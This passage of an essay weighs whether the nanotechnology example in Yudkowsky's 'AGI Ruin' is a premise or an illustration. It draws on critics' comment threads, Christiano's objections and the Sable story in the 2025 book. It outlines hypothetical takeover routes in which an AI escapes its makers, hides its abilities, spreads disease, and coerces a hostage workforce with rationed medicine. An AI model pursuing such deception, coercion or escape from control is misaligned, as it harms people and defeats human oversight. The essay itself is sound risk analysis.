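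The one-shot post listed more automated factories, better robots and further research on nanomachines among the developments that could overturn its conclusion, and predicted that they would take decades. All three are under way. They also weaken titotal's dilemma, which depends on an AI having to get its own automated laboratory built, slowly and under suspicion. Companies are now building such laboratories for commercial reasons and connecting them to AI themselves.

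## Whether the scenario was an illustration or a premise

Even if the critics were right about all the chemistry and the timetable, it isn't obvious how much that would weaken Yudkowsky's argument. Many defenders replied that the diamondoid bacteria were only an example and that a superintelligence could kill everyone some other way. titotal didn't claim otherwise. A LessWrong commenter complained that the 2023 article was framed as a response to worries about AI but mostly didn't address them. titotal denied ever having called it "a conclusive debunking of AI risk as a whole". It was an investigation of one method that Yudkowsky had proposed.

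### Picture, lower bound or premise

An example can play at least three roles in an argument:

- A *picture* helps people imagine something unfamiliar. It doesn't have to be possible. Teachers compare the atom to a small solar system, and nobody gives up on atoms when the comparison breaks down.
- A *lower bound* is supposed to show that an AI could do at least this well. The method has to be possible, although the AI might never use it.
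- A *premise* is something the argument can't do without. If it is false, anyone who wants to keep the conclusion needs a different argument.

The lower bound has a simple logic. Let F be the set of methods that would really work, and V(m) the result that method m achieves. An AI that picks the best method gets at least as much as it would from any particular one, m₀:

max V(m) over F ≥ V(m₀), provided that m₀ is in F

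If diamondoid bacteria were never a feasible method, Yudkowsky's example sets no lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, even though it may know far better methods than he does.

Yudkowsky introduces nanotechnology in item 2 as "the concrete example I usually use here", which sounds like an illustration. But in the same sentence he says that the lower bounds on what nanotechnology could do "are sufficient to carry the point", so the example also serves as a premise. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a LessWrong post about item 2, likewise treats independence from human infrastructure as the theory and the nanofactory as the example meant to support it.

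"Sufficient" doesn't mean "necessary", so the wording allows for other routes, but item 2 describes none. Readers who reject nanotechnology have only the general claim that a clever enough system would find a way, so the critics were right to check the one example given.

The importance of nanotechnology also depends on the conclusion being argued for. Under the LessWrong copy of titotal's article, a commenter called it a "load bearing part" of one scenario, in which AI kills everyone with no warning or sign of preparation. The commenter argued that if an AI could get self-copying factories without a long series of slow, expensive experiments, it could make its own computers and bypass the global supply chain. If it needed those experiments, the commenter thought such a surprise attack unlikely, but added that civilisation would not be invulnerable. The other participant replied that Yudkowsky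 often says nanotechnology isn't load-bearing. They can both be right, since nanotechnology could be essential to a sudden extinction but not to a loss of control to AI over several years.

### Nanotechnology elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*

Nanotechnology appears in several other items on Yudkowsky's list, in different roles. In item 3, on getting the AI's goals right on the first critical try, Yudkowsky describes five kinds of dangerous system. Two can build a nanosystem, one builds something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked, one can treat humans "as manipulable machinery", and one can improve itself until it is able to do such things. The point about having only one try would stand without the nanosystem examples.

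In item 6, Yudkowsky argues that whoever first has a safe and powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", one very large action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, with nanomachines that would have to find them in a complicated open environment. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as "a mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act would require.

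In item 11, "build nanotechnology" is an example of a task too expensive to fail at a million times, and any other enormous project would serve just as well. Yudkowsky's concern is that an AI's good behaviour, as well as its skill, would have to carry over to such a task from cheaper, safer ones. He adds that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice.

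So items 3 and 11 would be only slightly weaker if nanotechnology proved impossible or very slow to develop. Item 6 would be weakened more, because Yudkowsky's example of a rescue by a friendly AI depends on nanotechnology, as does the attack by a hostile AI in item 2. He could pick a different pivotal act, but he says nobody has named one that a weak, safe AI could carry out.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano thought the search for pivotal acts was misguided. He expected well-behaved AI systems to reduce the danger in smaller steps, by advancing safety research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. He also objected to item 11. He thought early systems would probably complete impressive projects by learning many small tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large collaborations, at first involving many people. If so, "build nanotechnology" would not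 require a single large jump from training to deployment.

### The sinking ship

Another discussion under the LessWrong copy of titotal's article began with a remark that nobody needs diamondoid technology to make tiny replicators that kill everything, because "highly engineered bacteria could do the trick". A critic replied with a story in which Alice repeats ten times that a ship is going to sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, who knows about thermodynamics and steel, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway, because it's going to hit a sandbar.

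The critic said that Alice could still be right. But he or she argued that people should notice when the reason for a claim changes and believe the claim at least somewhat less, particularly if Alice founded a group that talks about why the ship will sink.

A defender objected that the original theory was sabotage. An exploding boiler was one possible answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, but it wasn't the reason anyone had predicted the sinking. The critic didn't see what difference this made. If somebody warns about a lone saboteur and always says "by exploding the boiler" when asked how, then learning that a lone saboteur can't explode the boiler is some evidence that the saboteur is less dangerous.

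The next version parodied both sides. Alice now publishes *MacGyver Ruin*, a list of 43 points about MacGyver, the television hero who escapes from trouble with improvised gadgets. Point 2 is Yudkowsky's item 2 with boilers in place of nanotechnology, including the "lower bounds" that are sufficient to carry the point. In an answer that takes 24 minutes to read, Bob concludes that a saboteur would increase the risk somewhat, that the second guard would still be a bottleneck, and that much of practical sabotage is working out what went wrong with your last explosion, but he can only guess about MacGyver himself.

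The parody's author said that Bob's reply would make an exploding boiler seem a little less likely but wouldn't "measurably" change the probability of the ship sinking. The boiler was a concrete example, and the argument didn't depend on it.

The critic replied that if Alice's friends offered their ten most plausible ways to sink the ship and all ten failed, that should lower anyone's confidence, so a single failure should lower it by some smaller amount. The critic also argued that people would believe in MacGyver's powers less if his supporters had never offered any examples and had only insisted that he was good at improvising. Finally, the critic said it would be odd to learn nothing if someone predicted that MacGyver could win a chess game from a given position with a particular sequence of ten moves, then played those moves and lost.

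The defender said they meant "measurably" literally. If the probability of ruin was 56.4 per cent before reading Bob, they argued, it was still 56.4 per cent afterwards, because nobody has a model good enough to detect a smaller change. They asked the critic how much "some" meant.

Nobody gave a number for how much ruling out one route would lower the chance of an AI takeover, but the effect depends on how many other routes there are. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of being workable. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2 per cent, and ruling out one route lowers this only to 96.0 per cent. If there were only two routes, ruling out one would lower the chance from 51 to 30 per cent.

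The critic was right about the direction of the change, and the defender could be right that it's tiny. It would be larger if the routes shared a weakness. For example, if an AI couldn't develop new technology without long experimentation, many of the routes would be less likely to work. The change would also be larger if the alternatives were much weaker than the example that failed, and Yudkowsky presumably chose nanotechnology because he found it the most convincing.

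Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, commented under the EA Forum copy of titotal's article that she wanted similar technical breakdowns of other ways in which AI might cause doom very soon. She said she would be surprised if diamondoid bacteria were the only one that ran into engineering bottlenecks. Kokotajlo welcomed the idea but thought she was drawing the wrong conclusion. He argued that people in the 19th century couldn't have guessed how to build the marvels of the 20th, but could have predicted that many of them, such as heavier-than-air flight, would happen.

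That is a fair defence of predicting a result without knowing the method, but a weaker defence of predicting when the result will come. Someone in 1850 could reasonably have expected flying machines eventually, but had no good way of telling whether they would take five years or fifty. The timing matters here because item 2 requires the AI to be quick.

### Why a pandemic wasn't an acceptable substitute

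Yudkowsky treated the diamondoid bacteria as a step in his argument, not just an illustration of mass death that any other could replace. In the December 2023 argument over chemical bonds, he wrote that pandemics "aren't a locally valid substitute step in my own larger argument", because they would leave the AI without manufacturing of its own. The AI would need this to survive, since killing humanity would also end the human industry it depends on.

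This weakens the defence that opened the ship discussion. By Yudkowsky's own standard, engineered bacteria that only kill can't replace the nanofactory. They would also have to build things, as the repurposed algae in his reply do.

The premise is that the AI has some replacement for human infrastructure, and nanotechnology is one candidate. His remark doesn't make diamond-like machines a premise, because algae are ordinary biology and in the same comment he allowed that the argument perhaps "can and should be carried" without anything beyond biology.

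### Robots and a human workforce

Other commenters in that thread suggested ways an AI could survive without new chemistry. It could persuade people to build power supplies and data centres that largely maintain themselves, or wait until they did so for their own reasons. It could wait for general-purpose robots to become common and then take control of them by hacking. It could recruit people willing to help it against everyone else, then turn on them once it no longer needed them.

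One commenter had tried another version of the scenario on sceptical listeners. In it, the AI spreads a disease and controls the supply of a medicine that suppresses the disease without curing it. The AI keeps a small workforce alive with the medicine, choosing people who are unlikely to cause trouble. They maintain its hardware and start building a new industrial base while everyone else dies.

These stories avoid the chemistry problems that bhauth raised and most of the laboratory problems that titotal raised. But the AI in them loses secrecy and speed, because robots take years to build in large numbers and a workforce of hostages has a motive and the opportunity to sabotage the machines.

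Yudkowsky at first seemed to reject the robots as well. When a commenter proposed that an AI could sustain itself with conventional robots and "a moderate increase of intelligence" in controlling them, he called this false. He wrote that existing robots under a moderately smart intelligence couldn't rebuild a collapsed world economy, though "one well-directed algae cell could".

The commenter replied that the question was whether a superintelligence could sustain itself without people and without new hardware such as Drexler's machines, which a lot of people find too hypothetical to worry about. Yudkowsky said he rather expected that a superintelligence could rebuild the economy using existing robots, or even ordinary proteins ("static-cling spaghetti") if for some weird reason it wanted to. The commenter said the two of them seemed to expect the same thing, and explained that "moderate"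 had meant something like a future GPT-7 plus current robotics projects, as opposed to a GPT-142.

Yudkowsky's second answer is the clearest evidence that he doesn't regard molecular nanotechnology as a premise. A superintelligence that could get by with existing robots wouldn't need people, even if bhauth and titotal were right about everything. But he gave no argument that existing robots would be enough. Drexler published calculations that critics could check, whereas nobody in this exchange estimated how many robots would be needed, what they would have to repair first, or how long existing computers would last.

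### Chips without a supply chain

In a similar argument in the comments on *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, one commenter said that the case for AI risk doesn't require nanotechnology, because there are many ways an AI could take over and only one has to work. They accepted that an AI wouldn't openly turn on people until it could maintain its own computers, and that making AI chips currently takes a globalised economy. In their view, Yudkowsky brought up nanotechnology to show that a superintelligence might build its own infrastructure faster than people expect, and by methods they hadn't thought of.

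faul_sname, another commenter, replied that this was the very thing in doubt. The claim is that an AI could make something comparable to modern chips without giant supply chains or slow, expensive experiments, by what faul_sname called the "One Weird Trick" of nanotechnology or biotechnology. That is "exactly the assertion people are asking for evidence of", and it's central to the story of a sudden takeover.

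faul_sname also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that helps to make the objection precise. If a fraction p of a job can go s times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even a small share of laboratory work that intelligence can't speed up would greatly limit how quickly AI could develop a nanofactory. Suppose development would otherwise take 60 years, the low end of titotal's guess. If 10 per cent of that time were such laboratory work and the rest were thinking, the project would still take six years even if the thinking took no time. If the share were 1 per cent, it would take about seven months. Nobody knows the real share, and AI can also speed up laboratory work by running many experiments at once.

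The objection is a good one, and calling nanotechnology an illustration doesn't answer it. A defender who drops the nanofactory still has to explain where the chips will come from. Pointing to many routes helps only if several of them lead to working computers.

faul_sname also asked what future observation would count against the theory, for instance whether an AI that tried to betray people and failed would do so. This was the ship critic's worry in another form. If no failed example ever lowers anyone's confidence, it's hard to say what would.

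### What AI might do before nanotechnology

Christiano thought the scenario got the order of events wrong. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepted that sudden doom would follow if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, but he considered this very unlikely. He wrote that by the time an AI can decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems "will either kill humans in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development.

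Only one of those two possibilities is a disaster. In the other, people have much better science and tools by the time any human or machine can build a nanofactory, so an AI that tried to use one against them would face stronger opposition than it would from the unsuspecting world described in item 2.

Christiano argued that developers keep training their AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against the kind of system Yudkowsky often imagines, one that hides its abilities until it is ready to strike. He concluded that before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, others will "definitely" have done something slightly less impressive, so people would see it coming, at least in outline.

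Paul Christiano described his disagreements with Yudkowsky as "mostly stated without argument". One was a forecast that AI would speed up research before it could overpower humanity with nanotechnology. So far, events have followed that order. AI does a growing share of the research in mathematics and computing, and nobody has a nanofactory. This doesn't show what a superintelligence could do, which was Yudkowsky's subject.

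Christiano still agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that this might look like an abrupt coup. He thought less than a year might separate a world in which AI does only research from one full of killer robots. His position shows that a well-informed person can reject the nanotechnology story and remain very worried, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's near-certainty, with which Christiano disagreed.

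The right response depends on how an AI would gain power. faul_sname noted that the measures likely to prevent Yudkowsky's sudden takeover hardly overlap with those likely to prevent a gradual loss of human influence, although people call both "AI x-risk". Another commenter added a middle case, in which an AI gets smarter at a moderate speed and allies itself with a country that nobody can conquer. Suggested responses included pausing AI development in the sudden case and an arms race with more controllable AI in the middle case.

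A participant calculated how little time governments would have in the sudden case. A takeover within 90 days implies that the AI's resources double in less than a week. If nine out of ten equally strong blocs restrict AI and the tenth doesn't, the AI starts with a tenth of the resources and needs three or four more doublings, so the regulation delays it by less than a month. The participant doubted that such growth was possible from current technology. If such growth isn't possible, ordinary regulation has a much better chance of working, so the nanofactory's feasibility matters in practice.

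### Whether nanotechnology puts people off

The dispute over whether to use the example was ten years old by then. *For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post by someone finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, asked whether molecular nanotechnology was "putting our best foot forward" in discussions of friendly AI. The writer was already convinced that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents, without needing anything that might be physically impossible. Bringing in nanobots without explaining the physics set off "every crackpot alarm I have" and made the writer nervous about showing the material to colleagues.

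Yudkowsky answered that *Nanosystems* was the standard reference, that it contained a great deal of physics, and that people had already had this discussion. The writer replied that the matter might be settled for Yudkowsky but wasn't for his audience, and that relying on it would lose people who could otherwise accept the argument about AI.

Yudkowsky objected to what he saw as a change of subject, in which someone says a claim has no support and then, on hearing that it has massive support, says that mentioning it is still bad publicity. He said he would consider the second complaint only after an "oops" about the first. The post's writer denied that Drexler's work was massive support and said the post had been about publicity all along. But the post had also challenged the claim's support, comparing building a nanoassembler to making Lego structures by shaking a large bin of bricks while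 blindfolded.

Others in the thread anticipated the later arguments. One had always taken Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would invent a powerful technology or find a new use for an existing one, with nanotechnology as one option among a dozen. Another accused the writer of imagining AI as a human-like villain who wants to rule people, and argued that most possible AIs would care about humans only as raw material. The writer answered that people control a lot of resources, so gaining influence over them might be a young AI's easiest route to power.

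A commenter who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology from about 1997 to 2003 thought that Drexler had the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the technology went "well beyond what Drexler has claimed". The commenter asked whether Drexler had ever implied that the later steps would work without a lot of trial and error. titotal and the one-shot post made much the same objection ten years later.

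By December 2023 Yudkowsky was giving his own reason for preferring nanotechnology. He feared that if he talked about pandemics, people would think of films in which the heroes defeat the disease and track down the AI's hidden base. He wanted them to understand that in real life "you just fall over dead".

The commenter with the medicine story replied that most people know heroes win in films and may not win in life, but that fewer accept a scenario with "Drexler-style nanotech" in it, because it asks them to take sides in another fierce argument about future technology. The commenter had tried this on fewer than ten people. Someone else reported seeing several posts by AI sceptics who gave Yudkowsky's leaps about nanotechnology as a main reason for rejecting the whole argument. This evidence is thin, but all of it suggests that the nanotechnology made the argument less persuasive, and nobody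 reported listeners who had been persuaded by the diamondoid bacteria.

One advantage of nanotechnology as a public example is that nobody can build it. When the ship discussion returned to engineered bacteria, a commenter said that explaining which kind would be dangerous was "a rather serious infohazard", information that could itself do harm. Somebody replied that they knew how to stop any engineered bacteria but wouldn't reveal that either. Another participant pointed out that such secrecy weakens the public case and keeps sceptics from examining it, and suggested showing the details privately to experts both sides trust.

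### The story in the 2025 book

For *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares chose a scenario that doesn't start with a beaker of proteins. The middle part of the book follows Sable, an AI that escapes the control of the fictional company that made it. Sable gets money and human helpers over the internet. Later it arranges the release of an engineered virus that causes a mild illness and then, in many of the people it infects, cancer.

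Survivors need AI to design their treatments, so they keep giving it more computing power, and robots take over the work of people who are sick or dead. Sable becomes a full superintelligence only after this. It then develops advanced molecular technology, and the remaining people die as it uses the planet for its own purposes.

The book's story resembles the rationed-medicine story that a commenter recommended to Yudkowsky in 2023, though there's no sign that he took it from there. It is also consistent with his objection to pandemics, because the virus doesn't kill everyone and Sable keeps people alive while it needs them.

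He and Soares treat the plot as one way things could go rather than a forecast. They make the defenders' side of the ship argument with a comparison to chess, where you can predict that you'll lose to a much better program without predicting its moves. That prediction is persuasive for chess because people have watched such programs win many thousands of games, but nobody has yet watched a superintelligence try to replace the world's factories.

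The book's online supplement still defends nanotechnology, citing the molecular machines in living cells, such as kinesin, as evidence of what is possible. But in the story, nanotechnology has moved from the beginning to the end. Sable has largely won before it has any molecular machines, so a reader who thinks they are impossible can still follow the plot up to that point. The change weakens the argument in *AGI Ruin*, because Sable's takeover involves hospitals, data centres and robot factories, and people who are alive to see them have a chance to work out what is happening and stop it.
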